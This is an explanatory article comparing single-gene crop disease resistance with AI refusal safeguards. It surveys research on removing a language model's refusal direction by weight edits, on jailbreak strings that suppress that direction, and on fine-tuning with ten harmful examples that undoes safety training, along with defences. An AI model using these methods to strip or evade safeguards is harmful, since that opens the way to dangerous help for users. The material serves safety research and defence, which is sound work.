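# Evidence that single-feature AI safeguards fall to one targeted change

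## What is a single-feature safeguard, and why compare it with a crop's resistance gene?

An AI safeguard is a measure that keeps an artificial intelligence system from giving dangerous help, such as instructions for making a weapon or working code for breaking into other people's computers. Most such systems are large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. Developers protect them mainly by training the model to decline certain requests and by adding separate programs that check its inputs and outputs. Published experiments suggest that some of these protections depend on a narrow feature, and that a person who finds it can undo most of the protection with one change.

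Plant breeders encountered a similar problem decades earlier. A crop variety can owe its resistance to a disease to a single gene, which lets the plant detect one molecule that the disease organism makes. The gene gives no protection against a strain that no longer makes the molecule or makes it in a changed form. New resistant varieties have frequently failed within a few years of reaching farmers' fields (Chuma, Isobe and colleagues, 2011, *Multiple Translocation of the AVR-Pita Effector Gene among Chromosomes*). The problem continues, and *Beyond Resistance Genes* (De Silva and Fernando, 2026) lists failures in canola, tomato and wheat.

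The comparison is useful because plant pathologists understand in detail how resistance genes fail. For several crops, they have identified the plant's gene, the matching gene in the pathogen (the disease-causing organism) and the mutation that ended the protection, and they have checked the links between them by experiment. Claims about AI safeguards are much newer, and it is unclear how many would hold up to the same checks.

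### Gene-for-gene resistance

The plant side of the comparison begins with Harold Flor, a US Department of Agriculture pathologist who moved to Fargo, North Dakota, in 1931 to work on flax diseases, as Friesen recounts in *Introducing the H. H. Flor Distinguished Review in MPMI*. His best-known work was on flax rust, a fungus (*Melampsora lini*). Some flax varieties resist some strains of the rust and succumb to others. Flor studied how flax inherits resistance and how the rust inherits its ability to infect, so he had to crossbreed both the plant and the fungus. The rust suited this work because it goes through its sexual cycle on flax and not on a second host species, as *Unveiling the underlying complexities in breeding for disease resistance in crop plants* notes.

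Flor's central result, published in 1942, was that for each plant gene controlling the reaction to rust, the rust has a corresponding gene controlling whether it can infect the plant. Biologists call this the gene-for-gene relationship. *The genome sequence and effector complement of the flax rust pathogen* reports that they later found it holds for most interactions between plants and the pathogens adapted to them.

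In such a pair, the plant has a resistance gene and the pathogen has an avirulence gene. The second name is confusing because the gene often helps the pathogen infect plants. *Complex Interactions between Fungal Avirulence Genes and Their Corresponding Plant Resistance Genes* (Petit-Houdenot and Fudal, 2017) explains that pathogens release a set of molecules, called effectors, that interfere with the plant's defences and aid infection. Some plants carry a resistance protein that detects one of these effectors, either directly or through the changes it makes to another plant protein. Detection triggers the plant's defences, and the cells around the point of infection often die quickly, which stops the pathogen from spreading. An effector counts as an avirulence protein only in relation to a plant that can detect it.

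With one gene on each side, there are four combinations, which plant pathologists lay out in a table called the quadratic check.

| | Pathogen has the avirulence gene | Pathogen lacks the avirulence gene |
|---|---|---|
| **Plant has the resistance gene** | Resistance | Disease |
| **Plant lacks the resistance gene** | Disease | Disease |

Only one of the four combinations gives resistance: the plant has the gene for a detector, and the pathogen has the gene for what it detects. In the other three, one or both genes are missing, so the defence never starts and the plant becomes diseased.

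That reading was once disputed. The plant pathologist J. E. Vanderplank held that disease was the special event. In his account, host and pathogen proteins join in the three diseased cells, and resistance results when they fail to join properly. Both accounts fit the table, so choosing between them takes other evidence. Damann (1987), in *Where Is the Specificity in Gene-for-Gene Systems?*, argued against Vanderplank largely from missing genes. Flor had studied rust mutants, produced with X-rays, that could infect a flax variety resistant to the original strain. The way these mutants passed on the trait pointed to outright deletion of the avirulence gene, and a deleted gene cannot supply a protein that causes disease. The same argument applied to the plant, because wheat that had lost the piece of chromosome carrying a resistance gene reacted to stem rust just like wheat with the ordinary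 susceptible version. And when researchers moved DNA from one strain of a soybean bacterium into three others, the recipients lost the ability to infect certain soybean varieties, and none gained the ability to infect new ones.

Some diseases work the other way round. In Victoria blight of oats, which Damann compares with the flax case, the fungus makes a toxin that harms only oats with a particular gene. Disease therefore needs both genes, and the plant stays healthy in the other three cells of the table. *Epidemiological and Evolutionary Outcomes in Gene-for-Gene and Matching Allele Models* (Thrall, Barrett and colleagues, 2016) draws the general distinction between gene-for-gene systems, in which the pathogen infects when the plant fails to recognise it, and the opposite kind, in which it infects when the two match.

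This strongly affects how easily a protection fails. A Victoria blight fungus that loses its toxin can no longer cause the disease, but a rust that loses its avirulence gene can infect flax that used to resist it. A fungus can escape recognition in many ways. Petit-Houdenot and Fudal mention complete deletion of the gene, inactivation, reduced activity, and small mutations that hide the protein from the plant without stopping it from working. An AI filter that blocks what it recognises and passes everything else has the same layout as the flax table. A filter that passed only what it recognised as safe would have the layout of the oat table, but it would also block many harmless requests.

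Every plant has more than one resistance gene. Thrall and colleagues report several hundred immune receptors in a sequenced plant genome. When two resistance genes both match a pathogen, it has to escape both. This is the idea behind a pyramid, a variety that carries several resistance genes against the same pathogen. A crop depends on a single gene when only one of its resistance genes still works against the strains now in the field.

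### How the gene *Rlm1* failed

Oilseed rape, grown in North America as canola, ranks third among the world's oil crops, after oil palm and soybean. Stem canker, caused mainly by the fungus *Leptosphaeria maculans*, is one of its few diseases of worldwide importance. *Breeding and management of major resistance genes to stem canker/blackleg* (Vasquez-Teuber, Rouxel and colleagues, 2024) describes how the disease develops in Europe. Airborne spores land on the leaves, and the fungus grows down through the leaf stalk into the stem without visible symptoms. Months later it rots the base of the stem, and in severe cases the plant falls over and dies. The disease destroys an estimated 10 to 15 per cent of the crop worldwide each year. Farmers in continental Europe use little or no fungicide against it, so they rely very heavily on the plant's own genes to control it.

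*Rlm1* is a resistance gene that detects the product of the fungal gene *AvrLm1*. From 1996 to 1999, French farmers grew varieties with *Rlm1* on 43.7 per cent of the country's oilseed rape area, according to *Molecular screening for avirulence alleles AvrLm1 and AvrLm6 in airborne inoculum*. At first, most of the fungus in French fields carried *AvrLm1* and the varieties did well, but by the end of the decade most of the fungus no longer carried that gene.

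Plant pathologists call such an event a breakdown, meaning that a crop loses its resistance in the field once pathogens that escape recognition become common. Petit-Houdenot and Fudal say that the fungus overcame *Rlm1* in three years. Vasquez-Teuber and colleagues date the breakdown to 1999, while *Molecular screening for avirulence alleles AvrLm1 and AvrLm6 in airborne inoculum* reports that the resistance was ineffective by the 2000/2001 season, so the duration can only be given as about three years.

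The change in the fungus was simple. *AvrLm1* is the only gene in a stretch of some 269,000 letters of DNA. *Genome structure impacts molecular evolution at the AvrLm1 avirulence locus* reports the sequence of this region in one isolate (a strain grown from a single sample) that *Rlm1* plants could resist and in two that they could not. The two that the plants could not resist had both lost a piece about 260,000 letters long that included *AvrLm1*. The study also examined 460 isolates from France, Australia and Mexico, and more than 90 per cent of those able to infect *Rlm1* plants had a similar large deletion. Most of these deletions had nearly the same break points, so the researchers supposed that the deletion had happened once and then spread.

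The deletion of *AvrLm1* spread by natural selection. In a field of *Rlm1* plants, a spore with *AvrLm1* triggers the plants' defence and fails to grow, while a spore without it grows, reaches the stem, and leaves offspring on the stubble to infect next year's crop. More than two fifths of the national crop carried *Rlm1*, so spores without *AvrLm1* had a large advantage. The deletion itself arose by chance, whereas a person who alters an AI safeguard usually knows what the alteration is for.

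### How a language model comes to refuse

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for using them. When a message arrives, the program turns each piece of text into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic. The weights determine what each layer does, and the intermediate results are called activations. Unlike the weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next, activations differ with every message. A model of any substantial size has thousands of them for each piece of text at each layer.

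One can think of a list of activations as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a line through that space along which some property varies. For example, points far along the line might come from texts in French, and points far back along it from texts in other languages. Researchers have looked for directions that track many properties, including whether the model is about to decline a request. When they find one, they can test what it does by ablation, which means removing a single component, here the direction, to see what stops working, much as physiologists removed glands to learn what they do.

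Training sets a model's weights in stages. In the first and longest, the model predicts each next piece of an enormous body of text, and after every batch of predictions the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answers more likely. After this stage the model can continue any text plausibly, but little in its training makes it treat a request for a poison recipe differently from a request for a soup recipe. Developers then train it on a much smaller collection of requests with good answers, in which the good answer to a dangerous request is to decline. Usually, people or a second model then compare several answers to the same request, and further training makes the better-rated kind more likely. The resulting behaviour of declining certain requests is called refusal.

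Refusal is therefore encoded in the same weights as everything else the model can do. The model contains no list of forbidden subjects that an engineer could read. Only experiments can show how much of the network takes part in refusing and how hard the behavior is to remove, and the answers may differ between models.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. Companies use it, for instance, to make a model better at legal documents or at answering in a house style. Because the same kind of training taught the model to refuse, fine-tuning may also be able to remove refusal.

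A classifier is a program separate from the model it protects, though often a model itself, that labels messages as allowed or not. A developer may run one on the user's message, on the model's answer, or on both. It can block an answer even when the model does not refuse, and the developer can replace it quickly without retraining the model. But a classifier learns to recognize dangerous messages from examples, so it may miss one that looks like none of them.

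How much an outsider can do to these safeguards depends on who holds the model's weights. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers, where users can do little but send messages, although some companies also sell supervised fine-tuning. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Whoever runs a copy can read its activations, edit its weights, train it further, and leave out any classifier that the developer would have put in front of it. The developer cannot recall the copies. Independent researchers can also use this access to study how refusal works inside a model, so much of the evidence about refusal comes from open-weight models and may not apply to closed ones.

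A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging messages that gets past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most requests in a harmful domain. Experimenters usually measure how well an attack works by its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer.

### One feature, one change

A single-feature safeguard is a protection that works only while one identifiable feature is present or recognised. The feature might be a direction in the activations, a thin layer of safety training, or the familiar wording that a filter uses to recognise a forbidden request. "The model's values" and "the filter's understanding" are too vague to count as identifiable features, because any safeguard could be said to depend on them.

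A targeted change is one deliberate alteration aimed at that feature. People can make one in three ways. They can edit the model's weights directly. They can fine-tune the model on further examples, which also alters the weights, but the person chooses only the examples and the training procedure determines which weights change. Or they can change only the message, leaving the model and its classifiers as they are.

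These places fall on different sides of Flor's table. A reworded message resembles the fungus without *AvrLm1*, because the detector is intact but has nothing to detect. An edit to the weights, or fine-tuning that removes refusal, resembles the wheat plants that had lost their resistance gene, because the detector is gone. In the field, crop resistance almost always fails in the first way. The plants on French farms keep *Rlm1*, and the fungus changes. A developer who releases open weights has to plan for both kinds of failure.

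"One change" here means a change to one target, whatever its size. The deletion in the French fungus removed a quarter of a million letters of DNA, but it counts as one change because the missing piece contained only one gene. Similarly, an edit that removes a single direction can alter a very large number of weights. Cases are harder to classify when a change with one stated aim also disturbs several other things.

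### Three tests

The claim that single-feature safeguards fall to one targeted change is circular if safeguards are labelled "single-feature" if and only if one change has defeated them. The claim would then be true by definition, so no experiment could count against it, and developers could not use it to identify a vulnerable safeguard before it failed.

Plant breeding suggests that the number of features is hard to guess from performance, and that people can guess too high as well as too low. Vasquez-Teuber and colleagues write that before the 1990s, European breeders judged resistance to stem canker in the field at the end of a long season, after the plants had been through bad weather, other stresses and a mixture of fungal strains. Those conditions made it practically impossible to tell which genes contributed to resistance, and breeders generally assumed that many did. Tests on seedlings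 under controlled conditions later showed that single genes of the gene-for-gene kind also contributed.

Three questions help to keep a real case apart from a circular one:

1. Did anyone identify the feature independently of the failure?
2. Does removing that feature alone disable the safeguard?
3. Does the rest of the system keep working afterwards?

The evidence that *Rlm1* resistance depends on a single fungal gene is independent of its failure on farms. Vasquez-Teuber and colleagues recount that researchers in the 1990s crossed strains of the fungus in the laboratory and found that one gene, *AvrLm1*, decided whether the offspring could infect the rape variety Quinta. The later breakdown on farms could have contradicted this finding if the fungus had overcome the resistance with *AvrLm1* still in place and working. An AI study has similarly independent evidence if it first locates a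 feature by watching how a model handles harmful and harmless requests and only then interferes with it. The evidence is much weaker if the study starts from a jailbreak that worked and infers what the safeguard must have lacked.

Testing whether the loss of *AvrLm1* alone lets the fungus infect *Rlm1* plants requires comparing isolates that differ only in that gene. The lost piece of fungal DNA held no other gene, but isolates from different fields differ in many other ways, so a deletion common among the successful ones might only have accompanied the true cause. In *Lost in the middle of nowhere*, Gout, Fudal and colleagues (2006) put a functioning *AvrLm1* back into isolates that could infect *Rlm1* plants, and the plants resisted them again. The rest of each isolate's DNA still had whatever differences it had before, so the one gene must have changed the outcome.

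Researchers can test AI models similarly by adding a feature as well as removing it, and by making a change of the same size elsewhere in the model for comparison. If a change at a random spot does just as much harm, the feature wasn't special. The size of the effect matters too. If a model that used to refuse 95 of 100 harmful requests still refuses 60 after the change, the feature contributes to the safeguard, but something else accounts for the remaining refusals.

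A model too damaged to write a sensible sentence has also stopped refusing, but that makes little difference to anyone's safety. The same is true of a message so scrambled that it gets past a filter but means nothing to the model behind it. Attack success rates can hide these failures if the scoring counts every answer that is not a refusal as a success. Researchers need to check whether the altered model still does well on ordinary tasks, or whether the altered message still gets a useful answer.

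The equivalent question for the fungus is whether it can live without *AvrLm1*. It can, but it does less well. *Fitness cost of virulence differs between the AvrLm1 and AvrLm4 loci* compares isolates that were nearly identical except at *AvrLm1*, on plants without *Rlm1*, where having the gene did the fungus no harm. Isolates without the gene made fewer and smaller leaf spots, grew less far towards the leaf stalk and, in field trials, spread less well from leaf to stem, though they could still cause disease. The disadvantage was generally greater at another avirulence gene, *AvrLm4*, so the researchers suggest that the matching resistance gene, *Rlm4*, may be the better one to bring back into commercial varieties after a few years' rest. By the same reasoning, a safeguard keyed to something an attacker can drop with little loss is a worse choice than one keyed to something the attack needs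 in order to work.

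## How much of a model's refusal depends on one internal direction?

The best-known candidate for a single-feature safeguard is a direction in the activations of chat models. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open-weight models from five families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). In each model, they found one direction whose removal largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. Adding the same direction made the model refuse harmless requests too.

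### Removing and adding a direction

The researchers looked for the direction in the difference between a model's average activations on harmful requests and its average activations on harmless ones. Suppose a model had only two activations, averaging (7, 4) on harmful requests and (1, 4) on harmless ones. The averages differ only in the first number, so the direction lies along the first axis. Removing the direction sets the first number to zero, which turns both (7, 4) and (1, 4) into (0, 4). Later layers then receive the same numbers for harmful and harmless requests. The second number, which might represent the language of the request, doesn't change. Adding the direction means adding the difference, (6, 0), which turns the harmless (1, 4) into (7, 4). In a real model, the direction doesn't line up with a single axis, so removing it slightly changes nearly all of the thousands of activations.

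Removing the direction tests whether a model needs it to refuse, and adding it tests whether it is enough to cause a refusal. If the model still refuses without the direction, something else can produce refusals and the direction was not necessary. If adding the direction makes the model refuse a harmless request, the direction is sufficient, because the request itself gives no reason to refuse. Either result alone would be weak evidence. Removing something that every fluent answer depends on would also end refusals. And if a model had five separate triggers for refusal, adding any one might produce a refusal, even though the model could still refuse without it. Gout and colleagues used a similar pairing when they put *AvrLm1* back into fungus that lacked it.

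For the removal test, Arditi and colleagues used 100 harmful requests from a public collection. The unaltered models refused nearly all of them. With the direction removed, the models refused far less often and gave unsafe answers instead. The researchers scored every answer twice, once by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and once with a classifier that detects harmful content, so that a garbled answer would not count as unsafe just for lacking an apology. For the addition test, they used 100 harmless requests that the models normally answered. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

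The choice of direction was only partly independent of the safeguard's failure. Comparing averages produced many candidates, and the researchers kept the one that best removed and induced refusal on a small set of trial requests. The 100 harmful requests in the main test were not in that set, so the direction could have failed on them. It did not, which is enough to keep the claim from being circular. This evidence is still weaker than that from crossing strains of the fungus, which pointed to *AvrLm1* before the breakdown on farms.

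### Where the removal worked less well

A second test in the same paper gave less clear-cut results. It used 159 harmful requests and compared models with and without their system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. The table gives attack success rates as percentages.

| Model | Unaltered, with system prompt | Direction removed, with system prompt | Direction removed, without system prompt |
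|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

The system prompt made little difference to the attack on Qwen, but it blocked most of the attack on Llama-2. Llama-2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, while Qwen's is minimal. Arditi and colleagues checked whether the content of the prompts explains the different results. They concluded that it probably does not explain the whole difference, and that the two model families may respond differently to such instructions in general.

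Llama-2 70B with its system prompt does not behave like a single-feature safeguard. With the direction removed, it gave a harmful answer to fewer than one request in twenty, so something else presumably causes the remaining refusals. The system prompt offers little protection once a developer releases the weights, because anyone who can edit them can also leave out the prompt. But the result matters for the scientific claim that refusal depends on one direction, and even without the prompt, the Llama-2 models failed to give a successful harmful answer to between a fifth and two fifths of the requests.

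The altered models kept most of their other abilities. Llama-3 70B's score fell from 79.9 to 79.8 per cent on a broad test of academic knowledge, and from 91.2 to 90.8 per cent on school mathematics problems. Every model except Qwen 7B and Yi 34B stayed within the margin of statistical error on the general tests. Scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, with drops of 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Its questions cover conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss, so a small loss there is not surprising. Microsoft researchers later rated models altered in this way on a score that multiplies attack success by retained ability. The average was 69 per cent, so the removal is effective but well short of perfect.

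### The same direction and altered messages

Arditi and colleagues also found that changing only the message, not the model's weights, can suppress the direction. Certain strings of apparently meaningless text, added to a harmful request, can stop a model from refusing it. In the smallest Qwen model, one such string suppressed the refusal direction so strongly that the activations looked like those for a harmless request. Random text of the same length did not suppress the direction, so the effect did not come from the added length. The researchers tested only one string on one model and did not present the result as a general account of jailbreaks.

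Later work extended this finding to attacks made through the message. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, concluded that these attacks share a mechanism, which amounts to removing the refusal feature without editing the model. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that six kinds of jailbreak all reduced the direction's activity substantially, by 83 per cent in the strongest case. Direct edits and jailbreaks both suppress the same direction, which is good evidence that models rely on it to refuse in ordinary use and that it is not just a convenient place to break them.

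The form of a question can have a similar effect without any hostile intent. Safety researchers often test for hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) compares such questions with open-ended versions of the same items. For the open-ended questions that Llama-3.1 8B usually refused, its activations had a similarity to the refusal direction of about 0.11 to 0.12. For the multiple-choice versions, the similarity was less than 0.04, close to the 0.03 for harmless questions. Refusal partly returned when the researchers disabled a set of components that favour the answer letter, but not when they disabled other components at random. Results for a second model, Qwen3 8B, were weak and noisy. A multiple-choice safety score may therefore measure a model's knowledge without testing whether it refuses.

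### Different refusals, different directions

Models decline requests for many reasons, such as when a request is dangerous, is too vague to answer, or asks for something the model can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) collected 11 sets of requests covering such cases and computed a refusal direction for each set in three models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters.

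The directions were compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. In Gemma 2 9B, typical values lay between 0.4 and 0.6, or angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees, and several pairs were close to a right angle. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, so most of these directions are related, though clearly not the same. Directions for safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled those for vague or impossible requests.

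Yet adding each direction had almost the same effect. The test set held 200 requests, half of which called for a refusal, and the unaltered model refused half of each group. In 30 of the 33 combinations of model and direction, the altered model refused at least 90 per cent of both groups. The clearest exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which barely changed Qwen's refusal rate. None of the directions made the models noticeably better at telling the two groups apart, but the wording of the refusals varied by direction. One direction produced refusals emphasising that the model was not human, another produced claims of confusion, and others produced references to the law or moral judgements.

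Removing directions gave less uniform results. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but the models still refused about 30 to 50 per cent of the requests in the non-safety sets. Removing a mixed direction computed from all 11 sets ended 87 per cent of refusals of harmful requests in Qwen, 70 per cent in Llama 3 and 81 per cent in Gemma 2. On the same requests, removing directions computed from a single set mostly ended fewer than a quarter of refusals, and removing the general safety direction from Gemma 2 ended only 1.8 per cent. That last figure is hard to reconcile with the collapse of safety refusals reported in the same paper. At the least, how strong a safeguard appears depends a good deal on how well the tester has estimated the direction, so a model that still refuses after one removal may do so only because the estimate was poor.

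Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. A small core of these features recurred across all kinds of refusal, while many others belonged to one style or subject. Each direction seems to be a different mixture of the shared core and its own specialized features, so adding any of them also strengthens the core. This would explain why distinct directions have the same effect. Features picked at random had much weaker effects.

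*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found a similar division in Gemma 2 9B by removing parts of the refusal direction. Before the removal, the model formally refused one kind of request 65 per cent of the time and gave evasive answers, which changed the subject or softened the response, the other 35 per cent. Afterwards, formal refusals fell to 40 per cent, evasive answers rose to 50 per cent, and the remaining 10 per cent were neither. A test that only counted the phrase "I cannot" would have recorded a large loss of refusal, even though evasive answers replaced most of the lost formal refusals.

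### Cones of refusal

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, disputed in another way the claim that refusal depends on a single direction. They used a search, rather than average activations, to find directions that end refusal when removed, cause it when added, and leave answers to harmless requests alone. They then widened the search from single directions to whole regions.

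The regions they found are cones. Each cone is defined by several arrows that start at the same point, all at right angles to one another. It contains every mixture of those arrows, in any proportions, that doesn't reverse any of them. In a refusal cone, every such mixture controls refusal, so the cone contains infinitely many refusal directions. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Performance fell as they added dimensions, and faster in smaller models.

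Infinitely many directions could still belong to one mechanism. Even two directions at right angles may not be independent, because each layer transforms the output of the one before. The researchers found that removing one direction could weaken another at right angles to it in later layers. They therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the strength of the other unchanged throughout the network. They found several directions that came close to meeting it. Removing any one of these defeated refusal significantly more often than removing a random direction, though the effect shrank with each further direction they found. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together worked better than removing one, and removing four or more worked better than removing the direction based on averages.

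This is the best evidence that refusal involves more than one mechanism. But Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed other kinds of mechanism because they trained all the directions towards the same target answers.

Coalson and Hong looked for redundancy in four models and found that the extra directions did not keep a model refusing once the main one was removed. Removing the one direction based on averages still sharply raised the attack success rate on 200 harmful requests. They call such a safeguard fail-open, by analogy with a lock that opens when the power fails. If removing any one of several directions can end refusal, having more of them gives an attacker more targets.

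### Recognising harm and declining to help

Arditi and colleagues named their refusal direction for its effect and left open what it represents, which they said might be something like "harm" or "danger". If so, removing it would leave a model unable to recognise a dangerous request. But Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that recognising harm and refusing are largely separate.

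One study compared a model's activations at the end of the user's request and at the end of the formatting markers that follow it. The most informative cases were harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the request, activations for accepted harmful requests were close to those for other harmful requests. By the end of the markers, they were close to those for requests that the model was about to answer. The activations therefore tracked whether the request was harmful at the first point and how the model would respond at the second.

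To test whether the harm and refusal directions affect behaviour differently, Zhao and colleagues gave models a harmless request, then asked whether it could cause harm and required the answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", although the same direction makes a model decline ordinary requests. A reader of their post on the forum LessWrong objected that answering "No" is not really refusing, and that the result might undermine the idea that this direction controls refusal at all. The researchers replied that the name describes what the direction does, which is mainly to bring out the words models use to refuse. They consider it an open question whether models represent the more general idea of declining.

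The separation also helps to explain jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress refusal while the signal for harm remains strong. *HARC* (2026) confirmed that the harm and refusal directions are separable and found that different attacks suppress different ones, so it proposes a defence that ties them together. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found that in languages rare in training data, activations often still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but too little of the difference lies along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal.

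A model's internal signal that a request is harmful can persist even when the model no longer refuses, and developers can use that signal to detect harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that does this. It caught 75 per cent of the harmful requests that used persuasion to get past the model Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3, a classifier built to detect harmful content, caught 17.8 per cent. The signal also remained largely unchanged when they fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests. Like any classifier, such a detector helps only where the developer runs the model.

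### Models that reason before answering

Most of these experiments used chat models that answer immediately. Before answering, many newer models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that can run to several pages. Such a model can start to comply and then refuse, or the reverse, so refusal can occur at more than one point.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four open-weight reasoning models. They sampled several chains of thought from each model for the same request, then several answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain were much more consistent than answers from different chains, so the written reasoning influences whether the model refuses.

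The researchers then removed a refusal direction. Before the removal, GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, refused 93.4 per cent of 487 requests, some clearly harmful and some borderline. Afterwards it refused between 3.5 and 7.0 per cent, depending on where the researchers had measured the direction. Qwen3 8B's refusal rate fell from 60.0 per cent to between 7.5 and 8.5 per cent. These figures suggest that reasoning models are as vulnerable to this change as the older ones. The results were less clear for 24 requests that all four models had consistently refused. The researchers scored answers to these from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full and specific help, and the averages after removal ranged from 0.29 to 0.89.

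The change also damaged other abilities more than it did in the chat models of 2024. Scores on difficult reasoning tests typically fell by 5 to 30 per cent of their original value. After one version of the change, GPT-OSS-20B failed to finish 40 per cent of its chains of thought, sometimes because it repeated itself endlessly or produced gibberish. These models are therefore less clear examples of a single-feature safeguard by the third test, which is whether the rest of the system keeps working.

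In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of written reasoning on refusal from that of the activations. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason by imitating the output of a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1. When they altered the activations but kept the original reasoning, refusals turned into compliance in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 70 per cent without any reasoning. The written reasoning therefore preserved many refusals after the activations had changed.

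The protection disappeared when the model wrote new reasoning under the altered activations, and 94 per cent of refusals failed. About half of this effect (48 per cent) remained when the researchers restored the activations but kept the new reasoning. Reasoning can therefore provide a second support for refusal only if the change to the activations does not affect it. Someone who runs a private copy of the model controls both, and changing the activations also changes the reasoning without a separate edit.

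Neither study covered the leading commercial models. Yamaguchi and colleagues also warn against generalising from models that learned by imitation. In one such model, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether it would refuse. The outcome developed more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B, whose developer had trained it to reason about safety rules.

### Training refusal to survive a removal

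If the dependence on one direction comes from training, different training might reduce it. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traced part of the dependence to the examples that teach models to refuse, which tend to begin with the same words. During training, each example pushes the model's final activations towards whatever makes the next word of the approved answer more likely. If every refusal starts with "I'm sorry", examples about poison, fraud and weapons all push the activations in nearly the same direction.

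Labunets measures the spread of these pushes by their stable rank, which is low when they all point the same way and higher when they are spread evenly over several directions. For the opening words themselves, the stable rank is the number of examples divided by the number that share the most common opening. A hundred refusals that all start alike have a stable rank of 1. If 25 start in each of four ways, it is 4, but if 70 start alike, it is about 1.4, however varied the rest are. In experiments on a model with about one billion parameters, activations were more widely spread when the openings were more varied, and removing a single direction then did less damage. These experiments don't show how much variety would help in a model a hundred times larger.

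In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three small models on full refusals that explained why the request was unacceptable. After abliteration, which removes the refusal direction from a model's weights, these models' refusal rates dropped by at most 10 per cent, compared with 70 to 80 per cent for the ordinary models.

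Other defences train a model to refuse even when its refusal feature is suppressed. Yu and colleagues did this with three models, which became more robust against a wide range of attacks. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) reports that training of this kind cut the success rate of refusal removal from 53 to 10 per cent in Llama 3 8B.

Coalson and Hong found a direction that a model needed for refusal, removed it, and trained the model until it refused again. They then looked for the new direction it relied on, removed both, and trained it again. After several rounds, the model had several directions that could each produce a refusal when the others were gone. Across five models and six kinds of jailbreak, the method lowered attack success rates by 90 to 97 per cent, to an average of 1.6 per cent. The models still answered 88.5 per cent of harmless requests on average. However, those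 attacks changed only the message, and someone who edits the weights could in principle search for the new directions in turn.

Hiding the direction has worked less well so far than spreading it. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, altered a model's weights so that the usual comparison would give a misleading direction. With this defence, Llama 3 8B scored only 2.16 points higher on refusal after an attempted removal. Gemma 2 9B scored 14.70 points higher, but it lost more of its general ability and produced harmful output about as often as before.

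These results come mostly from small models and from attacks that the defenders chose. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites a comparison in which a persistent attacker who removed a direction succeeded 79 to 98 per cent of the time against models trained to resist other kinds of tampering, and 99 per cent of the time against an undefended model. Developers' ordinary improvements have not solved the problem either, since the same paper finds that recent open-weight models are not uniformly harder to strip of refusal than their predecessors.

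Refusal in ordinary chat models usually depends on one main internal direction. Many other features influence which requests a model declines and what it says, but they usually can't keep it refusing once that direction is removed. There are exceptions, such as Llama-2 with its system prompt. Coalson and Hong's results with retrained models suggest that the dependence comes from current training methods and that developers could train it out.

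## How little further training removes safety behaviour?

Unlike removing the refusal direction, fine-tuning doesn't require a person to know where in the model to look. The person supplies examples, and the training program determines which weights to change. In 2023, researchers found that fine-tuning on ten examples could undo much of the safety training in two widely used models.

### Ten examples

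Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested Meta's open-weight Llama-2 7B chat model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI did not release GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights, but it fine-tuned copies for customers on examples they uploaded. The researchers collected 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibit. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received a 5.

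Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent and cost less than 20 US cents. Training Llama-2 on ten such examples raised its rate from 0.3 to 50.0 per cent in five steps, each a single adjustment of the model's weights. The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had learned to answer harmful requests in general, even though their developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to make them safe.

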